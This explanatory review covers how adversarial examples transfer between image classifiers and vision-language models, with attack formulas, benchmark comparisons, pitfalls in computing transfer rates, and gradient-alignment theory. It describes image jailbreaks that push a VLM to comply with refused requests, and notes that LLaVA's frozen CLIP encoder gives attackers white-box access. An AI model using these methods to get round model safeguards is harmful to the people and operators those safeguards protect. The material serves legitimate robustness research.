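# Transferability of adversarial examples across models and tasks: measured causes and known limits

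## What it means for an attack to transfer, and how the models concerned are built

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Most research deals with images, where the change is a faint pattern added to the pixels. The attacker uses a model to compute this pattern, but the altered image often misleads other models too, including ones the attacker cannot access. Researchers call this transfer. Some altered images mislead almost every model tested, while others mislead only the model used to make them.

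ResNet-152 and VGG-16 are image classifiers with quite different designs. Each assigns a photograph to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) picked 100 photographs that both classifiers, and three others in the study, labelled correctly. They used ResNet-152 to alter each photograph until ResNet-152 mislabelled it, then tested the altered photographs on VGG-16. VGG-16 labelled 19 correctly and mislabelled the other 81, so those 81 attacks transferred.

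Here, ResNet-152 is the source model (often called the surrogate), which is used to make the adversarial examples, and VGG-16 is the target model. The 100 photographs form a clean-correct set, meaning that every model compared classified them correctly before any attack. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that succeed on the target model. In this case it is 81%, though other choices of denominator are defensible.

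In a harder test, Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance for each of the 100 photographs, far in meaning from the right one, and altered the images until ResNet-152 gave that label for all of them. VGG-16 gave the chosen label for one. With the same two models, the same photographs and about the same distortion, the transfer rate is therefore 81% or 1%, depending on whether success means any wrong label or the chosen one.

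### Altering an image with a gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The loss is large when the model gives the right label a low probability, and its gradient shows which way to change each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss.

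The attacker also sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, usually written as a fraction of the brightness range, such as 8/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spent the whole budget in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the loss and η the pattern to add. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so almost every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε.

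Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so faint a pattern can matter by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. For a fixed budget ε, the effect therefore grows with n. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 moves the sum by about 47. Random changes of plus or minus 8/255 would typically move it by about 0.12, because they mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. In one of their tests, a single step with a budget of 0.25 made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits.

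Most later attacks take many small steps. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual update, with δ for the perturbation so far and ℓ for the loss:

δ(t+1) = Clip_ε(δ(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ))

At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient, changes every pixel by a small amount α, and clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to within that limit. To produce a particular output, the attacker uses a loss that measures the distance from that output and changes the pixels to reduce the loss rather than increase it.

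Some studies don't cap the change to each pixel, so their rates need careful reading. Liu and colleagues instead reported the root-mean-square change, which was about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale in the ResNet-152 case. A budget of 8/255 would limit that change to at most 8, so their 81% rate applies to heavily distorted images. When they kept the root-mean-square change below 2, the images still fooled the source model but transferred poorly.

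Computing adversarial examples from a model's gradient requires that model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the attacked model's weights and gradients, and black-box otherwise. A transfer attack is white-box on the source model and black-box on the target model.

An untargeted attack is meant to cause any error, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular output chosen beforehand, called the goal output. The term "target model" refers to the model under attack in both cases. Gu and colleagues formally define an untargeted example as transferring when the top label of both models differs from the correct one, and a targeted example as transferring when the top label of both models is the goal label. The targeted condition is much narrower. With 1,000 categories, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack.

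### The first reports

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer. They measured transfer on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, by splitting its 60,000 training images into two halves and training small networks on each half. Test images altered to fool one network produced an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network of the same shape trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size produced error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, so transfer to the network trained on the other half was real but slight.

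When Szegedy and colleagues increased the perturbation's standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors below 3%. Transfer also depended on which network was the source. For the two networks trained on the same half of the data, swapping source and target at the original perturbation size lowered the error rate from 26.2% to 6.25%.

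Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm. Again using MNIST, they trained a deep network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and tested the adversarial examples made on each against the others. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on the logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. Deep networks were the most resistant targets, with misclassification rates between 0.82% and 38.27%.

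Not all of these rates are directly comparable. The attack on the decision tree made changes about a tenth as large as the others, because Papernot and colleagues could not tune it to match. The attack on the deep network and the logistic regression had a budget of 0.25, about eight times 8/255. In a separate experiment with a slightly larger budget, they trained several models of each kind on separate subsets of 10,000 images. Transfer exceeded 94% between logistic regressions and was at least 49% between deep networks.

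Digits are an easy setting, with tiny images and ten classes, but Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks also transfer between large networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Across the 20 ordered pairs among their five classifiers, untargeted attacks transferred at rates from 61% to 95%, and targeted attacks at no more than 4%. Making each adversarial image on four models at once and testing it on the fifth raised the targeted rate to between 11% and 46%, with somewhat greater distortion. Three of the five classifiers were ResNets that differ mainly in depth, and attacks transferred no better among them than from them to VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. With 100 images and five models, this is only weak evidence against the idea that similar architecture makes attacks transfer.

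### How source and target can differ

Two models differ least when only their weights, the numbers they learn in training, are different. This happens when networks of the same design are trained on the same data from different random starting points. Models can also share training data but differ in architecture, as with ResNet-152 and VGG-16, or share an architecture but differ in training data, as with the two halves of MNIST. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds differences of task, such as between a model that assigns every pixel of a scene to a category and one that locates objects in it.

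For models that take instructions, the prompt can also differ between when an attack is computed and when it is used. An attacker may compute an altered image using one question, and a user may then submit the image with another. Although the model's weights are the same, the attacker faces the same difficulty as in transfer between models, because the image has to work under conditions for which the attacker computed no gradients.

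Studies often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to attribute a low transfer rate to any one of them. Models assembled from ready-made parts make this harder, because two of them can share a component, including its weights, and differ in everything else.

### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. Many open VLMs consist of three parts in a chain.

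The vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. It is usually a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into small square patches and processes them together. Often it comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In the name ViT-L/14, "L" stands for the "large" version and 14 is the patch width in pixels.

The projector maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space, where each word or fragment of a word has its own vector. In the simplest case, the projector is a single matrix W. The encoder g turns an image X into Z = g(X), and the projector turns Z into H = W · Z. Each vector in H has the same length as a word's vector, so the language model can process the image and the question as one sequence. It then generates the answer one word or fragment at a time.

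Every stage of this chain is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients through the whole model or through the vision encoder alone. An end-to-end attack uses gradients from the output text back to the pixels. An encoder-based attack changes the image so that the encoder's vectors move away from those of the original picture, or towards those of some other content, and relies on the rest of the chain to turn the wrong vectors into wrong text. The attacker may want a particular caption, or may want the VLM to comply with requests it should refuse. An image optimised for the second goal is called an image jailbreak.

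### LLaVA and MiniGPT-4

Two open VLMs from April 2023, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, recur in the literature on transfer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, and *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model of the same name. The Liu group behind LLaVA is different from the one that ran the ImageNet experiments. Both models join a ready-made vision encoder to Vicuna, an open chatbot model based on Meta's LLaMA, and both were trained in two stages. A part is frozen if training leaves its weights unchanged.

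| | LLaVA (original) | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, followed by the Q-Former from BLIP-2 |
| Projector | one linear layer | one linear layer |
| Language model | Vicuna, 13 billion parameters (also a 7-billion version) | Vicuna (the paper gives no size) |
| Trained in stage 1 | projector | projector |
| Trained in stage 2 | projector and language model | projector |
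| Frozen throughout | vision encoder | vision encoder, Q-Former and language model |
| Stage 1 data | 595,000 image–caption pairs from Conceptual Captions | about 5 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, SBU and LAION |
| Stage 2 data | 158,000 instruction examples written by GPT models | about 3,500 detailed image descriptions |

The Q-Former is a small transformer that condenses the encoder's vectors into a shorter, fixed-length set before they reach the projector. Both it and MiniGPT-4's encoder come from BLIP-2, an earlier VLM. Zhu and colleagues trained a variant without the Q-Former, which scored 56.9 on one visual question-answering test, compared with 58.2 for the standard model, and 33.4 on another, compared with 32.2. The Q-Former contributes little to the model's ability, but an attacker who works end to end on the standard model still has to pass gradients through it.

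LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 share no trained component, although either could be summarized as "CLIP-type encoder, linear projector, Vicuna". Their encoders are different networks of different sizes, and their projectors have the same form but separately trained weights. Their language models also differ, since MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as released, while LLaVA's was trained further, according to Liu and colleagues, who state that stage 2 updated its weights along with the projector's. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) instead describes LLaVA's language model as frozen or lightly fine-tuned. The two VLMs have in common a starting point for the language model and some of the caption data.

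The original LLaVA kept its image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen during training, so anyone who downloads that CLIP model has LLaVA's exact encoder. An encoder-based attack made on it is therefore white-box with respect to LLaVA's encoder, even if the attacker never loads LLaVA. To mislead MiniGPT-4, the same images have to transfer to a different encoder, and labeling both results "black-box" obscures this difference.

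The version of LLaVA matters for the same reason. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the linear projector with a small multilayer network and uses Vicuna v1.5. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists its parts as CLIP ViT-L/14 for 336 by 336 pixel images, a two-layer projector, and a Vicuna 1.5 fine-tuned from Llama 2, whereas the first Vicuna came from the original LLaMA. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The 336-pixel CLIP is a separate release with its own weights, so an attacker who wants to match LLaVA-1.5's encoder exactly has to use that release.

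LLaVA-NeXT, also called v1.6, changes how images are processed by passing the full image and smaller pieces of it through the encoder separately, then joining the resulting vectors (*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). An adversarial pattern computed for a single pass over the whole image therefore reaches the encoder several times, at more than one scale.

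## How a transfer rate is calculated, and what distorts it

The 81% transfer rate from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 is easy to interpret because Liu and colleagues used only photographs that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly. Many studies don't restrict their images this way. Studies also differ in which errors they count and what they compare the count with, so the same experiment can yield several quite different rates.

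### One invented experiment, several rates

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher makes adversarial examples from 1,000 images on a source model and tries them on a target model. The target model labels 700 of the original images correctly. After the attack, it mislabels 450 images, including 190 of those 700. Random noise of the same size makes it mislabel 70 of the 700. When the researcher attacks the target model directly, using its gradients, 665 of the 700 attacks succeed, a white-box success rate of 95%.

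| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate after the attack | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Rise in the error rate | 450 / 1,000 − 300 / 1,000 | 15 points |
| Clean-correct rate | 190 / 700 | 27.1% |
| Excess over random noise | 190 / 700 − 70 / 700 | 17.1 points |
| Normalised rate | 27.1% / 95% | 28.6% |

The raw error rate is the share of all altered images that the target model gets wrong. It is the simplest measure, but here it includes 260 images that the model also got wrong before they were altered. Subtracting the original error rate of 30% undercounts the successful attacks, because the model now gets 40 of its 300 original errors right, and these offset 40 of the 190 successful attacks.

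The clean-correct rate avoids both problems by leaving out every image that the model misclassified before the attack. Its 95% sampling error, 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is about ±3.3 points with 700 images, and ±7.7 points with 100 images and a rate of 81%, as in Liu and colleagues' study. A study that compares several models must keep only the images that all of them labelled correctly, because otherwise each model's rate has a different denominator. This shared set consists of easier images, however, and shrinks as the study adds models.

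*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains an example of the problem with raw rates. The study used 5,000 ImageNet images that four standard classifiers labelled correctly, and counted every error on the altered images as a success. One of the defended models it attacked, a robustly trained network labelled FD, was not among those four and mislabels 18.6% of the original images. The listed success rate against FD for PGD, a standard version of the many-step attack described earlier, is also 18.6%. Another robustly trained network mislabels 22.2% of the originals and 22.1% of the altered images. PGD caused no net increase in errors on either network, although the listed rates suggest that it succeeded on about a fifth of the images.

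If the attack in the invented example were targeted and the target model gave the goal label for 14 of the 700 images, the targeted rate would be 2%. Counting only images that the model labeled correctly before the attack also ensures that it wasn't already giving the goal label. For models that answer in free text, someone first has to decide which answers count as wrong or as matching the goal.

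Studies also differ in how they treat attacks that fail on the source model. Gu and colleagues' definition requires both models to err, whereas Zhao and colleagues look only at the target model's answer. This makes little difference when an attack nearly always succeeds on its source, as most untargeted attacks do, but targeted attacks often fail there. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a targeted version of the BFA attack. It succeeded on its source model for 27.0% of images and on three other models for an average of 0.6%. Counting only the images that had misled the source would raise the 0.6% to at most 2.2%.

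The normalised rate corrects for something else, the target model's own resistance to attack:

normalised rate = transfer rate / white-box rate on the target model

A transfer rate of 10% is low if white-box attacks mislead the target model 95% of the time, but high if they mislead it 12% of the time. To compare models that differ in this way, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the white-box success rate. The resulting normalised rate can exceed 100%. In one of their tests on VLMs that differed only in their vision encoder, images made with one encoder misled the VLM with another encoder 34.8% of the time, while images made with that VLM's own gradients misled it 33.2% of the time, which gives a normalised rate of 105%.

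The ratio is also unstable when the white-box rate is small. PGD transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to a robustly trained one on two of 500 images, and an attack called P2FA did so on three. The normalised rates are 1.2% for PGD and 30% for P2FA, because white-box PGD misled the robust network on 161 images and white-box P2FA on only ten. One extra image is no evidence that P2FA transfers better, so a normalised rate should be reported with its counts.

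### Shared weakness or damaged image

An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the target model errs, whatever the reason. The target may respond to the added pattern in the same way as the source model, which is what most research on transfer tries to measure. The pattern may instead obscure what the image shows, so that almost any model would do worse. Many studies use a budget of 16/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 6.3% of the brightness range in either direction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted success at this budget may reflect image damage and so overstate how much the models have in common.

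To test this, they made adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-50 with seven attacks and tried them on three other ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used 500 images that were classified correctly before any perturbation. They ran the attacks first with the common settings, then with a smaller perturbation budget, a target class, or both. The rates below are averages over the three target models, except in the last column.

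| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255, on the source itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 27.0% |
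| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% | 100.0% |

OPS, a 2025 attack that combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image, transferred best in every setting. Cutting the budget to a quarter of its size reduced its transfer rate from 71.9% to 14.3%, although the attack still misled ResNet-50 itself on 96.4% of images.

A perturbation budget of 4/255 is unlikely to damage the image seriously, so the transfer that remains at that budget is good evidence of a shared weakness. The size of the drop from a larger budget is harder to interpret, because a smaller budget also restricts perturbations that exploit a shared weakness. The rate would fall whether the lost transfer came from image damage or from a shared weakness.

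The results at 16/255 also show that a perturbation's size alone isn't enough to mislead these classifiers. PGD had the same budget as OPS but misled them only 6.2% of the time, so OPS's success must depend on the particular pattern it produces. The choice of source also matters a great deal. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a robustly trained Swin-B as the source, PGD's rate against ViT-B rose from 3.0% to 71.4%. They take this as evidence that the usual settings can overestimate transfer. The rise would also be expected if the new source produced patterns that exploit something the models share.

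Targeted attacks test transfer more directly, because a classifier will rarely give a merely damaged image the one label out of 1,000 that the attacker picked. Image damage is therefore a poor explanation for the 11.7% targeted success rate that OPS achieved.

The near-zero targeted rates for the other attacks are weaker evidence, because some of those attacks often failed even on their source model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues allowed ten steps, which was probably too few. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and they used the same budget and also ResNet-50 as the source. The most successful attack, L2T, learns which transformations to apply to the image at each step. It produced the goal label for 41.5% to 93.6% of images on seven undefended target models. Much of the transfer between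 current classifiers at 16/255 must therefore involve more than damage.

However, a low targeted rate doesn't show that the corresponding untargeted successes came from damage to the image. Zhao and colleagues point out that a targeted attack has to represent the target class in the image, while an untargeted attack only needs the model to be sensitive to small changes.

A noise baseline measures how many errors a random change of the same size would cause, which neither control does. The researcher adds random noise to the same images, for example by moving each pixel value up or down at random by the full budget, and counts the resulting errors. Szegedy and colleagues included such a comparison in 2013, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not.

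In the invented example, noise accounts for 70 of the 190 successes, which leaves an excess of 17.1 points. The margin of error on that excess depends on how many images are misclassified under both the noise and the attack. It is about 2.8 points if the attack succeeds on every image misclassified under noise, and 4.3 points if it succeeds on none of them.

Independent noise in each pixel is a lenient baseline, because attacks often produce smoother and more structured patterns that may cause more errors. A stricter baseline adds to each image the perturbation computed for a different image. This keeps the perturbation's strength and texture but removes its fit to the image.

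The budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so two attacks with the same budget can alter images to very different degrees. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks at 16/255 on five measures of visible difference, and almost all the attacks designed for transfer changed images more visibly than PGD did. Some of their advantage over PGD in transfer could therefore come from greater distortion. To address this kind of problem, Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, clipped all attacks to a common maximum change and also reported SSIM, a score for the structural similarity of two images.

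### Averages and best cases

A researcher with several source models has to choose how to combine their results. In another experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues generated adversarial images with PGD at 4/255 on each of three robustly trained classifiers and tested the images on a fourth, a ResNet-50. The transfer rates were 6.8%, 7.4% and 7.0%. Their average, 7.1%, is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the three sources at random and makes one attempt per image.

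The alternative is to count an image as a success if its version from any of the three sources misleads the target model. This rate could be as low as 7.4% if all three sources work on largely the same images, and it is 21.2% if no image works from more than one source. The three separate rates don't show where in this range the actual rate falls.

To reach the best-source rate, an attacker would have to submit all three versions or know in advance which source would work for which image. A black-box attacker making one attempt does not know this, so the best-source rate is an upper bound on that attacker's success rate. A fair alternative is to choose one source using a separate set of images and report its rate on the test images.

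The best-source rate also rises with the number of sources, even if the individual attacks get no better. Ten sources that each succeed 10% of the time, independently of one another, would give a best-source rate of 65%. A noise baseline for that figure therefore also needs ten random draws per image. Attacks that use several source models together to make one adversarial image don't get this increase, because the attacker submits only that image.

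Averages over target models can mislead if they include the source model. Wang, Ge and colleagues report overall averages for 13 models, usually including the ResNet-50 used to make the examples. MI-FGSM, a many-step attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, has a listed average of 38.3%, which falls to 33.1% without the white-box result on ResNet-50. The problem is larger for attacks made on four models at once, because four of the 13 results are then white-box. The basic attack of this type has a listed average of 66.8%, but it averages 52.2% on the nine models it didn't use. MI-FGSM averages 27.7% on those nine, so using four sources still helps considerably.

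### Two re-evaluations of published attacks

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to make adversarial images transfer better, usually with a comparison in which the new method performs best. Two groups have retested many of these methods under the same settings.

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks, published between 2018 and 2023, in five categories. In their main comparison, they generated adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on four undefended models (DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). The study also covered 11 defences, including one commercial service. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. The group's earlier paper, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), had described existing evaluations as unsystematic and sometimes unfair. In the later study,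 they judged only about half of the published comparisons to be fair.

Some attacks transform the image before computing each gradient. DI, the earliest of these, randomly resizes the image and pads its edges, which makes the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel positions. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), which introduced DI, reported an average success rate of 73.0% for a version with momentum, in a test based on a 2017 competition. That figure mixes perturbation budgets, because the test randomly assigned each batch of images a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255.

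Later attacks replaced resizing with other transformations. TI shifts the image, SI scales its pixel values, VT adds random noise, and Admix blends in images from other classes. Some also average the gradient over several transformed copies at each step, but in their papers the DI baseline uses only one copy.

Zhao and colleagues measured how the number of copies affects a comparison between VT and DI, using Inception-v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target. VT with 20 copies transferred at 68.62% and DI with one copy at 65.38%, so VT appeared better by about three points. When DI also used 20 copies, its rate rose to 76.46%, almost eight points above VT.

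Their results from ResNet-50, with settings chosen for a fair comparison within the category, show the same pattern.

| Attack | Year | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 2019 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI | 2020 | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT | 2021 | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix | 2021 | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

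DI leads on all four undefended models, though by only one point over VT on the vision transformer. This lead holds only within its category. FIA, a method from another category that disrupts the features most important to the source model's decision, reached 88.4% on Inception-v3 and 61.8% on the vision transformer.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its transformed images. They measured how much each transformation changed the classifier's score for its top label. DI had by far the largest value (0.23), and Admix had a negative one (−0.035). This matches DI's rank as the best attack and Admix's as the worst, but it explains the attacks in between less well, because VT changed the score less than SI did yet transferred better to all four models.

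The number of steps can also distort a comparison. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attacks that use momentum converged within ten steps, and running them longer sometimes reduced transfer. Other kinds of attack needed more than ten steps, so stopping every attack at ten, as many studies do, favours the momentum methods. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps.

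The review and benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The source was ResNet-50 for most attacks, and the other targets were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. Nearly every untargeted attack scored about 40% or more against a robustly trained model, including one-step attacks that did poorly elsewhere. Some of these high scores are probably due to the benchmark's use of the raw error rate.

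The benchmark shows little steady progress. VMI-FGSM, which combines VT with momentum, averaged 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, ten scored lower. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%, below the simpler MI-FGSM's 38.3%. Among attacks that transform the image, DEM averaged 68.1%, and seven of the 15 listed after it scored lower. But some recent methods made large gains. MEF reached 77.5% in the gradient-based group, and OPS reached 91.2% among attacks that transform the image.

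Wang, Ge and colleagues blame part of this on authors who leave out strong earlier methods or compare attacks across categories. Transforming the image usually helps more than changing how the attack uses the gradient, so a mediocre method of the first kind can easily beat a good one of the second. They also identify several technical choices that make published rates hard to compare:

- Two studies can use the same model name with different weights. A widely used software library, torchvision, has replaced its ResNet weights with versions that are harder to attack.
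- Some studies test the altered pixel values at full numerical precision. A real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds each value to one of 256 levels and may compress the image.
- Many recent attacks compute several gradients per step. With 20 copies and ten steps, an attack needs 200 gradient computations, compared with ten for a basic attack, and papers often don't report this cost.

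The two re-evaluations rank DI and Admix differently. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, DI averages 49.6% and Admix 56.6%, whereas Admix came last of the five attacks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The number of copies is a likely reason. Wang, Ge and colleagues gave all attacks the same budget and number of steps, but they don't say that they equalised the number of copies. In their results, DEM, which is close to a version of DI that averages over several resized copies, scored 18.5 points higher than DI.

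Reported transfer rates can differ even when researchers use a shared benchmark. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran OPS with the code library that Wang, Ge and colleagues maintain, using ResNet-50 as the source, ImageNet-compatible images and a budget of 16/255. They report a transfer rate of 65.0% to a vision transformer, while the benchmark lists 90.6%. For MEF, they report 33.8% and the benchmark lists 68.4%.

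The benchmark counts all errors and the other study counts only errors on clean-correct images, but this difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The clean-correct set would have to exclude about 73% of the images to raise the rate from 65.0% to 90.6%, even if OPS misled the transformer on every excluded image. Different weights under the same model name and different step sizes are possible causes.

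## What theory says about when an attack must or cannot transfer

An attacker computes a perturbation from the source model's gradient, but its effect on the target model depends on the target's gradient. For a small perturbation, the target's loss changes by approximately the dot product of the perturbation and the target's gradient, and most theory of transfer starts from this approximation.

### The gradients of the source and the target

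Close to an image, a model's loss changes almost linearly. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the target model's loss by about the dot product δ · g_T, where g_T is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.

The attacker knows only the source model's gradient, g_S. The fastest way to raise the source model's loss with a step of length e is to move straight along g_S:

δ = e · g_S / ‖g_S‖

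The bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Putting this δ into the dot product gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ e · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. An attacker with the target model's own gradient would get a rise of e · ‖g_T‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

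For an image with two pixels, a source gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so a step of length 0.1 along it is (0.06, 0.08). This step affects three possible target models as follows.

| Target | Gradient | Length | Cosine | Rise from the transferred step | Rise from a white-box step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| B | (12, −5) | 13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| C | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

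The step aligns better with A's gradient than with B's, but B's loss rises more because B's gradient is much longer. C's loss does not change, although a white-box attack on C would work.

A low cosine also means the attacker needs a larger perturbation. With a cosine of 0.05, a transferred step has to be 20 times as long as a white-box step to raise the loss by the same amount. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that very faint perturbations fooled the source model but transferred poorly. A cosine of 0.05 is still well above chance. In a colour image with 150,528 values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude, so random noise of the same length would have about a twentieth of the effect.

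When the budget limits each pixel instead of the total length, the largest possible rise in loss is the budget times the sum of the absolute values in g_T. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn for a linear model. In the example, moving each pixel by 0.1 raises A's loss by 0.2, as much as a white-box attack would, and B's by 0.7 out of a possible 1.7.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and proposed three quantities that should affect transfer:

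- The size of the target's gradient, S = ‖g_T‖. A larger gradient makes the target more vulnerable to any source.
- Gradient alignment, R = cos θ.
- The variability of the source's loss surface, V = E[ℓ_S²] − (E[ℓ_S])². This is the variance of the source model's loss ℓ_S at the attacked point when someone retrains the model on fresh samples of the same kind of data.

Demontis and colleagues added V, which does not appear in the derivation, because an attack with many steps climbs to a peak in the source model's loss. If retraining the model on another sample moves that peak, the peak was probably specific to that model, and a different model is unlikely to have one in the same place.

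They relate S and V to a model's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit its training data. In a test on images of the digits 8 and 9, they trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of classifier. The simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. They argue that simpler models are harder to attack, and that attacks built on them transfer better because their loss surface varies less. They warn that S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, whereas R can be used to compare sources of different kinds.

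The formula may also explain why transfer can depend on which model is the source. Swapping the source and target leaves the cosine unchanged, but the gradient length is always the target's. A difference in gradient length could produce a gap like the one Szegedy and colleagues found when they swapped the two, but so could a difference in how close each network was to misclassifying the images.

The linear approximation holds for very small steps or for models whose loss curves little. A real attack that takes many steps within 16/255 on a deep network may meet neither condition. In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, OPS transferred far more often than PGD with the same source, targets and images. The models' gradients at the original images were identical in both cases, so S and R measured there cannot explain the difference. At best, they help explain why transfer differs between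 pairs of models under the same attack.

### Bounds on the probability of transfer

A model errs only when its loss changes enough, so a formula for the rise in loss does not give a transfer rate. *TRS* (2021), named after a method for training groups of models among which attacks transfer poorly, gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. For a targeted attack, this is the probability, over all inputs, that both models classify the original correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label after the attack.

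| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F, G | the source model and the target model |
| e | the greatest allowed length of the perturbation |
| α | the largest allowed share of attacks that fail on the source |
| η_F, η_G | each model's error rate on unaltered inputs |
| cos_min, cos_max | the smallest and largest cosine between the two models' loss gradients, over all inputs and labels |
| β | smoothness: moving the input a distance d changes either gradient by at most βd |
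| d_F | the shortest push along its gradient that the source needs, over all inputs |
| d_G | the longest push along its gradient that the target needs, over all inputs |
| ξ_F, ξ_G | each model's average loss for the correct label on unaltered inputs |
| ℓ_min | the smallest loss that either model assigns to the goal label on any unaltered input |
| B | an upper limit on the length of either model's loss gradient |

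For each input, the needed push starts from the goal label's loss before the attack, minus the loss of whichever label the model favours afterwards. Dividing by the length of the gradient for the goal label turns this drop into a distance. To allow for curvature, d_F first subtracts βe²/2 from the drop and d_G adds it. With signs arranged so that needed pushes are positive, the lower bound is

P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [e(1 + α) − d_F(1 − α)] / (e − d_G) − [e(1 − α) / (e − d_G)] · √(2 − 2cos_min)

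The square root is the distance between two unit vectors whose cosine is cos_min. A perturbation of length e may move less far along the target's gradient than along the source's, but by at most e times that distance. A higher cosine therefore gives a stronger guarantee of transfer.

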